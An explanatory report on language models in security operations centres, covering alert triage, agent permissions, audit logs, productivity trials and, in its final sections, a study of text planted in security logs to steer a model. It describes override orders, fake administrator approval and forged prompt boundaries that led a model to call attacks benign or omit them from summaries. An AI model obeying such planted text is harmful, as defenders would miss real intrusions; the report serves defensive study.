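# Security of AI Systems in Cybersecurity Operations: Attacks, Privacy and Audit Logs

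## Security operations centres and the models that work in them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools an organisation uses to watch its computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Large companies, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure run their own SOC or pay an outside firm to run one. Many SOCs now use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to read records of computer activity, sort alerts and, in some products, act against an intruder.

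A model working in a security operations centre (SOC) is both part of the defence and a possible target for attackers. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, treats securing AI systems and using AI for cyber defence as separate areas of work, and a model in a SOC belongs to both. The model reads text that attackers can write, often has permission to make changes, and sees personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

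### One login, from event to response

Suppose an employee logs in at a company's Lisbon office at 09:30. At 10:14, someone signs in to the company's email service from Singapore with the same account. Analysts call this pattern an "impossible traveller", because nobody can travel that distance in 44 minutes. The second login may come from a thief with a stolen password, or from the employee using a service that routes internet traffic through another country.

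The office login server and the email service each write an entry with the time, the account, the network address and the outcome. These entries are part of the company's security logs, the records of events in the systems it defends, and are first stored on different machines. A SIEM (security information and event management) system collects the logs in one place, compares them with rules and a baseline of ordinary activity, and raises alerts, according to *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security agency. Before comparing the entries, the SIEM has to put them into a common form. One product may label the network address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and two servers may record time in different zones, which could make the 44 minutes look like several hours. If the company collects logs from only ten of its twelve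 login servers, the SIEM cannot detect what happens on the other two.

At this stage a language model mostly helps engineers write detection rules. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) describes a Google product that turns reports of new attacks into rules and tests them on synthetic events. Practitioners are warier of letting a model monitor raw logs. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs. About half could imagine models finding anomalies in logs unaided, but they objected to the volume of data and to the element of chance, with one saying, "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms."

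When the impossible-traveller rule fires, the alert joins a queue for triage, where analysts decide which alerts are real attacks and which to handle first. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes first-tier analysts as either closing an alert or escalating it to more senior colleagues. Escalating a harmless alert wastes an analyst's time, but closing a real one is worse because it may receive no further review while the attack continues.

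Most alerts are harmless, often because a rule has correctly matched something that looks suspicious but is normal in that company. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, 10,000 alerts would include about one real one. A classifier that caught it and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 100 false alarms, so roughly one flagged alert in a hundred would be an attack.

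Models already triage security alerts. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent starts automatically when a supported alert appears and gathers evidence. It then closes the alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves those it judges to be real attacks open for an analyst. It handles patterns such as password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts, though its coverage of login alerts was still in preview when Microsoft documented it. One security chief whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, was already using a model on impossible-traveller alerts.

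If someone escalates the Lisbon alert, investigators might check whether the account started forwarding its mail or whether the Singapore address tried other accounts. Each check requires a search in the SIEM's own query language, and a model can translate the question from plain English. One of the practitioners praised the tool built into a SIEM, while others got faulty queries from general-purpose chatbots.

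A model with access to the SIEM can also run the searches. In the test environment that Tsegai and colleagues built, the model starts with only a single alert. It runs a search, reads the records that come back, uses them to choose the next search, and finally closes or escalates the alert. An empty result may mean that the account forwarded no mail or that the search covered the wrong hours, but the models in the study often took it as a reason to close the alert.

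Response is the last step. Many organisations use a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which runs a playbook, a set of steps fixed in advance for a given kind of event. ASD's ACSC gives quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials as examples. For the Lisbon account, a playbook might end all open sessions and require a new password. A badly configured platform can misclassify ordinary behaviour as an attack and cut off a legitimate user or service, a risk that predates language models. A model can recommend a playbook, carry out some of its steps, or write the incident report afterwards. Practitioners rated report writing among the most useful and most feasible tasks for a model.

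### Assistants, agents and their permissions

An assistant classifies, summarises or advises while a person acts. An agent can use tools, for example to search logs, block an address or change a setting. Vendors make a similar distinction. The Microsoft blog post *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026) classes incident summaries, query writing and draft reports as "assistive" AI, and triage and multi-step investigation as "autonomous". Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* contrasts chatbots and summaries with agents that do the work themselves.

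The same underlying model can serve as either. What turns it into an agent is its connection to tools, and the label "autonomous" is a poor guide to how much harm it could do with them. Its permissions are a better one. An agent in a SOC may be able to:

- **Read alerts and security logs.** An agent cannot do triage without this.
- **Read the content of communications.** Microsoft's triage agent needs access to the text of emails when it handles phishing reports, but not when it handles login alerts.
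- **Change the status of an alert**, which includes closing it.
- **Write detection rules**, and so influence which events raise an alert in future.
- **Store lessons for later cases.** Microsoft's answers to common questions about its security agents give the example of an analyst who tells the phishing agent that a certain sender is the company's training supplier. Administrators decide who may give such feedback, because a false lesson would distort later verdicts.
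- **Act on the defended systems**, by locking an account, isolating a machine or blocking traffic. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026), the security firm Blackpoint Cyber now sells an agent that contains account attacks by itself when its confidence is high.

Microsoft states that none of the six agents covered in those answers takes irreversible actions, and cites changes to an alert's status as easy to reverse. Analysts can reverse such a change in the software. But even an agent that can only close alerts can allow lasting harm, because analysts need a reason to reopen an alert, and reopening it a week later does not take back the emails a thief has read in the meantime.

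### Why text can steer a model

Software engineers have long known about attacks in which a program runs data as a command. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form, and a poorly written program runs it. The fix is to send the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never runs the contents.

Language models have no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes this weakness to how the models work. An application combines its own instructions and the material for the model to read into a single text, the prompt. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token from all the preceding ones. Nothing in this process marks which tokens are instructions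 and which are material to read. Developers can label the untrusted text and train a model to give priority to its operator's instructions. Both measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in the untrusted text.

Prompt injection exploits this gap. An attacker places text in a model's input that makes the model do what the attacker wants. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in data the model was asked to read, so the attacker needs no access to the model. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat the sentence as part of its instructions.

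An attacker can reach a model in a SOC through the logs it reads. For example, the attacker types a sentence into a login form instead of a user name. The login fails, as the attacker expected, and the server records what was typed. The SIEM stores the entry, and a model that later examines the failed logins reads the sentence with the other evidence. Planted text is text that an attacker writes to influence a model and that ends up in security logs or other system data.

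Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, describe an attacker who can only send traffic to a public service. The attacker has no password, no access to the internal network and no way to alter a log after the system has stored it. They know that a model reads the logs somewhere downstream, but not what instructions it has. They may want the model to label a real attack harmless, leave it out of a summary or advise doing nothing. *Poisoning the SOC*, a 2026 conference abstract by Seymour, adds that attackers who target agents may also aim to trigger decoy investigations and direct the agents' tool calls.

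David C passes on the rule that, to limit the damage, a model that processes information from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Outsiders write part of a SOC's logs, so the rule, applied strictly, would give an agent that reads them only an outsider's privileges, and the agent could not close an alert or lock an account.

### Who writes a log entry, and whom it describes

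An outsider controls only some parts of a log entry. The fields that Pandey and Bhujang treat as under an attacker's control include requested web addresses, browser names, attempted user names and the names in DNS queries (the lookups that turn a site's name into a network address). Several of these fields can also identify a person.

| Part of the entry | Who determines its content | Personal data? |
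|---|---|---|
| Time and outcome of a login | The server | When linked to an account |
| Network address | The connection; an outsider can change it but cannot write a sentence in it | Often |
| Attempted user name | Whoever fills in the login form | Often, and people sometimes type a password there by mistake |
| Browser name | The visitor's software, which the visitor can set to send other text | Seldom by itself |
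| Requested web address | Whoever sends the request | Sometimes, for example when it contains an email address |
| Name in a DNS query | Whoever causes the lookup | Can show which sites an employee visited |

The attempted user name in a login record is difficult to handle because an analyst needs it to see whose account is under attack, but it often identifies a real person and a stranger can enter any text there. Planted text is more likely to appear in failed logins, since a successful login normally contains a genuine account name. Logging systems shorten and reformat entries, so some planted text will not reach the model intact.

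### Security logs and audit logs

A security log records what happened in the defended systems, and the model reads it as evidence. An audit log records what the model read, decided and did. In the Lisbon case, the security log would show a successful login to the employee's account at 10:14 from an address in Singapore. The audit log would show that at 10:15 the triage agent opened the alert, searched the account's last 30 days of logins, judged the alert false and closed it. If the login turns out to be an intruder's, investigators need the security log to trace the intruder and the audit log to find out why nobody stopped them.

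The two can overlap in content. David C advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool use. A failed tool call, for instance, may be an early sign of an attacker refining an injection. But a full copy of a SOC model's input includes the security log entries it read, with the personal data and any planted text in them.

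### Three disputes

People who build and run these systems disagree about how much a model should be allowed to do. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that acting late is riskier than acting in error, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another thought automated actions were too dangerous. Security chiefs in the same study considered automation unavoidable given the number of alerts they receive. Ramsey and Chakravarty propose that agents gather and weigh evidence, while fixed playbooks keep high-impact actions under an analyst's control.

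The second dispute is over how much data a model may access. A SOC manager in the interviews had a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because it lacked information about the company's routine, which is a reason to give it more context. In the Lisbon example, the employee's travel bookings might settle the matter in seconds, but the model would need access to that personal information. Some products already monitor staff closely. Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents* describes one that ranks alerts about employees who upload files to personal cloud storage or open sensitive data outside working hours.

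The third dispute concerns the record of what the model did. The activity map that Microsoft describes for its security agents gives each step's title, status, duration and time, but no detailed account of what the agent did. The triage agent also explains each verdict, but the model writes that explanation itself. An investigator who doubts it would want the records that the agent read and some assurance that nobody has altered them since. Keeping those records means storing more personal data for longer, which raises the second dispute again.

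## Arguments for and against letting models respond to attacks on their own

Supporters of automatic response point first to a shortage of staff. Thurner and colleagues interviewed security chiefs who spoke of billions of alerts a day. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) cites a Vectra AI report that as many as 67% of incidents go unresolved. Vectra sells detection software and benefits from a large figure, but Ndichu and colleagues describe the same overload. Analysts who face constant false alarms suppress whole classes of alerts or skim them by severity score, which leaves gaps that skilled attackers can use. Even an imperfect verdict from an agent may be an improvement if nobody would have looked at the alert.

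Speed is the other practical argument for letting models respond on their own. In the data that Bono and colleagues studied, organisations took a little under an hour on average to resolve an incident. That average leaves out the time before an analyst opened the incident, and it excludes incidents that took more than 12 hours. In the Lisbon example, an hour would give the intruder time to forward the employee's mail and write to colleagues in the employee's name. An agent could lock the account before an analyst had opened the alert. Practitioners also said that defenders have to keep pace with attackers, who have begun to use models too.

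Supporters can also cite measured gains in speed and accuracy. Most of the measurements come from companies that sell the products, and most concern models that help an analyst decide, not models that respond on their own.

### Measured gains when an analyst decides

Microsoft ran the earliest trials on Security Copilot, for a time called Copilot for Security, an assistant that summarises incidents, explains scripts and suggests next steps. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), outside participants logged into a security console set up for the experiment, where they summarised an incident, analysed a script, wrote an incident report and worked through a guided response. The white paper *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports that a random half had Copilot.

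Microsoft says its Office of the Chief Economist ran one trial of Copilot with people new to the profession and a second with experienced staff. The company's infographic *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot* gives a sample of 147 security professionals. Bono and colleagues put the saving in task time at 23%. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports a later, similar trial with administrators who were fixing sign-in and device problems. Copilot users took 31% less time and were 35% more accurate. These results are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones Microsoft tested.

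Bono and colleagues turned to records from live operations because a test console leaves out the interruptions of a working day. They compared 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, using about 95,500 incidents from 180 days in 2024. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in resolution time at the non-adopters from the change at the adopters over the same period. This cancels out a general rise or fall in the difficulty of incidents.

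Three months after adoption, adopters took about 30% less time to resolve incidents than the comparison group's record would predict. There was no reliable difference in the first two months. The 30% estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and Bono and colleagues do not claim that Copilot caused the drop. An organisation might hire more analysts in the same year that it buys Copilot, and the organisations that expect to gain most are the most likely to buy it. The study also measured only how quickly analysts closed incidents, not whether they closed them correctly.

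The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, measured accuracy as part of a test for *Beyond the Hype* (2025). Researchers randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC work and incident response to investigate two simulated alerts with or without an agent from the company Dropzone AI. One alert concerned access to files in Amazon's cloud storage and the other failed logins. The group without the agent used ordinary tools from Amazon and Microsoft, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025).

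Participants with Dropzone finished 45% faster on the storage alert and 61% faster on the login alert. They also judged more accurately whether the alert needed further action. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports their accuracy as 97% on the storage alert and 85% on the login alert, compared with 68% and 63% for the group without Dropzone. Virtualization Review printed 86% and 81% for the group without Dropzone, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 percentage points. The Alliance's figures are more reliable because they match the range of 22 to 29 percentage points in its own summary, although its press release swaps the gains for the two alerts.

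The Alliance also reported that Dropzone made analysts more resistant to fatigue. The Alliance scored each investigation against seven expected steps, and from the first alert to the second the score fell by 29% without Dropzone and by 16% with it. There were only two alerts, of different kinds, so part of that fall could be because the second was harder. Dropzone supported the project as a corporate member of the Alliance. According to the press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), the company had no influence on the content.

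### Measured gains when an agent closes reports by itself

Microsoft's later trial is more relevant to the dispute over autonomy. Its Phishing Triage Agent examines emails that employees report as suspicious and, like the company's alert triage agent, closes those it judges harmless, so analysts see only the rest. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's test of this arrangement before the product's general release.

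The trial used 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders found 11 of them malicious. Bono recruited 167 outside security analysts and gave each a queue of 25 emails to mark as malicious or not. Their pay depended partly on speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious email earned four times as many points as correctly identifying a harmless one.

Bono divided the analysts at random into three groups. A control group of 52 worked through a randomly ordered queue without the agent. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and their queue began with the emails it had judged malicious. The remaining 59 got the same order but did not know an agent had arranged it. Comparing the last two groups separates the benefit of a sorted queue from the benefit of seeing the agent's verdicts.

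The analysts who saw the agent's verdicts still read the whole queue. To estimate what would happen in the real product, Bono kept their answers on the emails the agent had judged malicious and treated the agent's verdict as final on the rest. By this estimate, these analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work as the control group. About 83% of the gain came from not reading the emails the agent had dismissed, and 17% from its verdicts and explanations.

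The result is inflated because the agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails. In Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples, precision (the share of flagged emails that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious emails that the agent flags) were both closer to 80%. At those rates, the gain was 5 times. It fell to 3.1 times when Bono also assumed that a fifth of reported emails were malicious.

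The reported 77% improvement in accuracy has the same weakness. The figure refers to the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are reasonably high. The average score rose from 0.53 in the control group to 0.93 with the agent. Most of the improvement came from precision, which rose from 0.42 to 1.00. Precision with the agent had to be 1.00, because the agent had raised no false alarms and the calculation included no other emails that analysts could have marked wrongly.

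With the less accurate agent, the F1 score was 0.77, still 48% higher than without it. Recall was 0.70, compared with 0.79 in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant after Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience. An agent of that quality would save a lot of time and prevent many false alarms, but the trial provides no evidence that it would find more attacks.

No attacker tried to influence the model in any of these studies, and none of the studies let a model lock an account, block traffic or isolate a machine. The evidence for automatic response therefore comes only from results on sorting and investigation.

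### Errors, missing context and responsibility

Many practitioners who use models still want a person to decide how to respond to an attack. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people at 17 organisations, all of whom had experience with models. Each listed possible uses, ranked them by impact and feasibility, sketched an ideal workflow and then argued against it. Most preferred models that assist people to models that act on their own. They considered incident analysis valuable but thought models could not yet do it well enough.

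They worried mainly that a model would err by doing too little or too much. One analyst feared that a wrong answer would leave an attack only partly contained, with attackers still active in the network. A SOC manager worried that an agent would interrupt the business by blocking a legitimate partner's domain or isolating a critical server. Other participants doubted that a model could recognise a new attack by a sophisticated group, since it would have seen no data about the group's tools. This doubt is a prediction, and Thurner and colleagues caution that security experts may misjudge why models fail.

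A more specific complaint was that models lacked context, as with the nightly backups. About half the participants blamed their own SOCs for this. One engineer described customers whose security products worked badly together or had never been switched on, so no model could draw on all the data. Almost everyone suggested letting the model look up company records before it answers, but only one participant had such a system in use.

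If missing information is the cause, better connections between systems should weaken the objection over time. But in Help Net Security's *Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations*, Kim Hammar, who researches how models can plan responses to attacks, calls completely autonomous response in the next few years "unrealistic" because networks, attacks, security environments and regulations differ from one organisation to another. Hammar's objection is to complete autonomy. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) presents a model that helps operators choose a response, and products that handle one narrow kind of attack, such as Blackpoint's agent for account attacks, are already on sale.

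The argument from responsibility does not depend on how accurate the model is. A security chief asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor would answer for a model's mistake. The chief said that customers whose files an attacker had encrypted would want someone to be accountable and would not care about the technology. The European participants got little help from the law. One was convinced that no regulation applied, while another regarded the rules as "showstoppers", especially for automation.

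Requiring a person to approve each action formally answers the security chief's question, but that person may not really decide. A SOC manager described how people come to trust a model in daily life, carry the habit into work and start skipping reviews, so that the model gradually makes more of the decisions without anyone having chosen that. Many participants expected to adopt models despite such doubts because their competitors were doing so.

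### What analysts do with models at work

Records of actual use show analysts using models cautiously, though the records come from a few sites. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months from May 2023. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4. About 31% of the queries were about computer commands, often what a command does, and 22% were requests for help with writing. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

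Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence and explanation to recommendations, and advise designers to show evidence first. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that funded the research with eSentire, repeats this conclusion in its *AI cybersecurity study*. But the set-up may explain much of the result. GPT-4 was not connected to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so analysts who could not show it the whole case had little reason to ask for its verdict. Use was also uneven, with one analyst sending about 600 of the queries. The researchers did not measure whether GPT-4's answers were right or improved anyone's decisions.

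Banstola, Irving and colleagues gave a model far more access. Their *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where two doctoral researchers worked as analysts and built an agent for their colleagues. For a typical alert, the agent checks whether an outside address has a bad reputation, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it, and traces the machine to its owner. It then drafts a report, which an analyst reads before deciding what to do. All the agent's tools are read-only, so a mistaken run wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the defended systems.

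A small group of experienced analysts used the agent on real alerts during the last four months. In more than 90% of cases, they reused its output in the report that closed the ticket. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time, based on their own estimates of how long the work used to take. Banstola and colleagues attribute the high reuse to evidence that was easy to check. For example, the agent presented its findings in the format analysts already used and attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted.

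The 90% figure measures acceptance, which could be high because the reports were correct or because analysts had stopped checking them. An accuracy test would be needed to tell which. The researchers had also built the tool and worked beside its users, who may have wanted it to succeed.

The same research group at the University of South Florida helped run a second project inside a multinational company. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of work with 18 participants, including the security chief and the SOC director. The researchers built tools that help analysts find the root cause of an incident, identify machines and write queries. The staff were sceptical at first but became regular users as the researchers revised the tools with them. Both projects show that a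 SOC can benefit from a model without letting it act. Neither tested a version with more permissions, so they don't show that it would have done worse.

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of writing incident summaries, using 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to Hahn and colleagues, summaries written by the model alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and the model wrote together, the work took less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent. A Microsoft marketing sheet reports that professionals with Copilot scored 49% higher for the content of their summaries in a randomised trial. The two findings are compatible, since Microsoft tested people working with a model and the errors that Kramer and colleagues found came from a model working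 alone. Newer models may omit less, but someone who reads only the summary cannot tell what it leaves out.

Evidence from outside these workplaces is thinner. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines practitioners' discussions on Reddit. Banstola and colleagues summarise that study and a separate set of interviews as showing wide use of models alongside concerns about reliability, checking and data leaks.

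### Attackers who adapt to the model

Supporters and opponents of automatic response disagree partly because they make different assumptions about attackers. In the productivity studies, every mistake by a model was accidental or, in the phishing trial, inserted by the experimenter. But an attacker who finds wording that an agent dismisses can use it again, perhaps against every customer of the same product. Even if the agent misses only one malicious email in five on average, that attacker's success rate could be close to 100%, and with automatic closing no analyst would see the emails.

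Thurner and colleagues did not list prompt injection among the risks they showed participants, but participants kept raising it. One engineer thought the danger was high for models open to the public and lower for private ones. A red teamer, whose job is to test defences by attacking them, replied that a model on a company's own server is still a target. The red teamer's view fits a SOC better, because a SOC's model reads some text written by outsiders, wherever it runs.

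Supporters of automation can answer that attackers also mislead people, for example with phishing emails. In Microsoft's trial, analysts working without the agent missed about a fifth of the malicious emails. But a trick that fools one analyst may not fool another, while copies of the same model are likely to share a weakness.

### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

Human review is the usual safeguard, and Microsoft's phishing trial tested it. Since the agent had made no errors on the sample, Bono created some. For a false dismissal, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached a plausible reason taken from a harmless email. Bono made false alarms in a similar way. Each analyst who saw the agent's verdicts saw one error of each kind. Bono had told this group that the agent was right in about 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless ones.

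| What the agent had decided | Wrong answers by analysts who saw its verdict | Wrong answers by analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrongly | 46% | 17% |

The two differences for emails the agent had judged malicious are small enough to be chance. Bono takes this as evidence that analysts did not simply approve the agent's alarms. Analysts with the agent also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group. Even so, about half of the analysts in each group called a harmless email malicious when the agent had wrongly flagged it. If a similar rate held for containment, a person asked to approve each action would stop only about half of the mistaken ones.

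The agent's verdicts had a much larger effect when it judged an email harmless. Correct verdicts of this kind cut analysts' wrong answers from 35% to 14%. When the verdicts were wrong, analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails, compared with 17% without the agent. A person who only confirms an agent's dismissals is therefore a weaker check than one who examines the email independently.

Bono argues that the product should automatically close reports the agent dismisses, because analysts mostly agree with those dismissals and reviewing them takes time and adds little protection. Going by the trial's rates, however, review would still catch some malicious emails. Out of 100 malicious emails, an agent with 80% recall would dismiss 20. Analysts who saw its verdicts would recover about 11 of those, while automatic closing would miss all 20. Whether catching those 11 emails justifies the work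 depends on how many thousands of harmless reports analysts would have to read to find them, and on how much damage they would have done.

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. In the Cloud Security Alliance's test, the group without Dropzone was wrong far more often than the group with it, yet both rated their confidence at between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 4, Virtualization Review reports. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), which tested people looking for phishing and intrusions first alone and then with a model, warns that poorly calibrated confidence can lead people to rely too much on a model or miss chances to correct it.

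The practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study rated over-reliance as the most serious of the five risks they discussed, above invented answers and data leaks. They attributed it to time pressure, fatigue and lack of expertise. Some pointed out that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, although junior staff are supposed to gain most from its help. Many wanted models to give reasons and sources, but one engineer had seen models give sound reasoning for wrong answers. The borrowed reasons in Microsoft's trial worked in much the same way. Screenshots and raw records, like those the university's agent attached, may help more because an analyst can check them against the original system.

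### What delay and error cost

The remaining disagreement is about potential losses. Suppose an alert has a probability *p* of being a real attack. Waiting for an analyst causes a loss *L* if the attack is real, and acting at once causes a loss *C* if the alert is false. Acting at once causes a smaller average loss when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*).

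Whether an agent should respond on its own depends heavily on the action. In an invented example, an hour's delay in responding to a real attack does 50 units of harm, and wrongly locking an employee's account does 1. The agent should then lock the account whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 2%. If the action is to isolate a server that handles payments, and doing so by mistake does 100 units of harm, the chance must be above about 67%. An agent whose alarms are right 80% of the time would meet both thresholds, but the classifier described earlier would meet neither, because only about one in a hundred of its flagged alerts was real.

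This explains much of the disagreement among the practitioners. The analyst who considered delay the greater risk was thinking of a locked account, while the manager who feared disruption was thinking of servers and business partners. The calculation also assumes that the agent's alarms are as reliable during an attack as they were in testing. An attacker who can trigger false alarms could use automatic locking to shut employees out of their accounts.

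A middle position is to set the degree of autonomy for each task. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, chosen according to the task's complexity and risk. Under this scheme, an agent might lock a single account immediately but ask an analyst before isolating a server.

Closing an alert is harder to place on such a scale because it is easy to reverse but can leave an attack undetected. Most of the practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' interviews considered a missed attack far worse than a false alarm and wanted models to err on the side of raising alarms. By that reasoning, a SOC should sooner let an agent lock an account than close an alert without human review. Microsoft's triage agents instead close alerts they classify as harmless and leave the response to people.

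## Whether text planted in logs can change what a model concludes

An attacker can plant text in logs to make an assistant wrongly dismiss an alert, even if the assistant has no tools. The attacker only needs to change the assistant's label, summary or advice, because a person or another program will act on it.

### Why logs are an easy route

To plant text for a model that browses the web, an attacker has to get it onto a page and wait for the model to visit. Planting text in logs is easier because the defender records the attacker's requests by design. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a single request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it. For example, an attacker might probe a website for a database weakness and add, in the same web address, a remark that the request is harmless, and the log would record both.

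A SOC cannot delete every suspicious log entry, because it would lose its record of the attack. By contrast, a web assistant can skip a suspicious page and use another.

Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, describe a second route, which bypasses the victim's own servers. SIEMs often look up suspicious network addresses in outside databases of known threats, and some of these databases accept reports from the public. An attacker can report an address and plant text in its description. The text reaches the model when that address next appears in an alert.

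### What worked on one model

Pandey and Bhujang ran the most detailed comparison of different kinds of planted text. They generated log entries from templates, using field names and attack types from two public research datasets. Each test used 120 entries that recorded attacks and 80 harmless ones. A program planted text in every attack entry, in one randomly chosen field that an outsider could write to. They had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have superseded, read the entries.

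The researchers wrote four kinds of text:

- **Override orders** tell the model to ignore its instructions and call the entry harmless.
- **False claims of authority** imitate a note from a SOC administrator who has already approved the entry.
- **Forged structure** imitates the markers that separate the log from the rest of the prompt, so that the log seems to end early and a harmless verdict seems to follow it.
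- **Disguised orders** are override orders with a prefix that makes them look like encoded data.

The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response, with either no defence or one of three simple ones. The simplest defence put tags around every field and warned the model in its instructions that the contents were untrusted. The second added a filter that blanked out likely injection phrases before the model saw them. The third kept the tags and the warning but, instead of using the filter, limited the model to fixed answers, such as one of three labels or one of three prepared recommendations. Four kinds of text, three tasks and four set-ups make 48 conditions.

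The table gives the attack success rate in each condition except those with disguised orders, which never worked.

| Task and planted text | No defence | Tags and warning | Tags, warning and filter | Tags, warning and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label: override order | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label: false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label: forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
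| Summary: override order | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary: false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary: forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Advice: override order | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Advice: false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Advice: forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

An attack on a label succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign, and an attack on advice succeeded if the model recommended doing nothing or discouraged escalation. The main figures have a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points, so small gaps between neighbouring cells are weak evidence of a real difference.

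Override orders never changed a label. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that developers have trained models to resist this well-known pattern. Their simulated analyst, based on older research, had predicted that such orders would usually work. When the model had no defence, false claims of authority led it to label 82 of the 120 malicious entries as benign. The researchers think the model still detected the signs of an attack but gave them less weight once an apparent administrator had vouched for the entry.

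In all 48 conditions, the malicious entries contained planted text, so the study does not directly measure how often the model mislabels such entries without it. The entries with disguised orders come close to providing that baseline. The model mislabelled none of them, so the other kinds of planted text probably caused the errors.

### Why summaries are the weakest point

Planted text can influence more decisions when a model writes a summary than when it assigns a label, because the model must also choose which details matter, what to leave out and how strongly to word a doubt. In one of Pandey and Bhujang's examples, a web address contained an obvious database attack, followed by text that faked the end of the logs and a verdict that the entry was harmless. The model's summary described the entry as routine traffic that had already been classified as benign.

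The model rarely gave such an explicit verdict. In most of the distorted summaries, it left the attack out, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitoring program that searched for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these summaries.

The scoring explains a little of the gap between tasks. A summary that played down an attack counted as a success for the attacker, but a label of "suspicious" instead of "malicious" did not. But fewer than 8% of labels were softened this way, and counting them would raise forged structure's success rate against labels from 17% to at most 25%, still far below 96%. The researchers did not show the summaries to analysts, so nobody knows how many would have misled an analyst who could also see the alert.

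Fixed answers stop the model from writing a misleading paragraph, but they don't stop a forged ending from influencing how it interprets the entry. With forged endings, the model still picked the harmless sentence from the list for 38% of malicious entries. On labels, fixed answers did worse against false authority than the tags and warning alone, at 33% compared with 15%. Pandey and Bhujang think a narrow choice may push an uncertain model towards "benign". The filter, by contrast, removes some of the false claims before the model reads them.

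### How far defences in the prompt help

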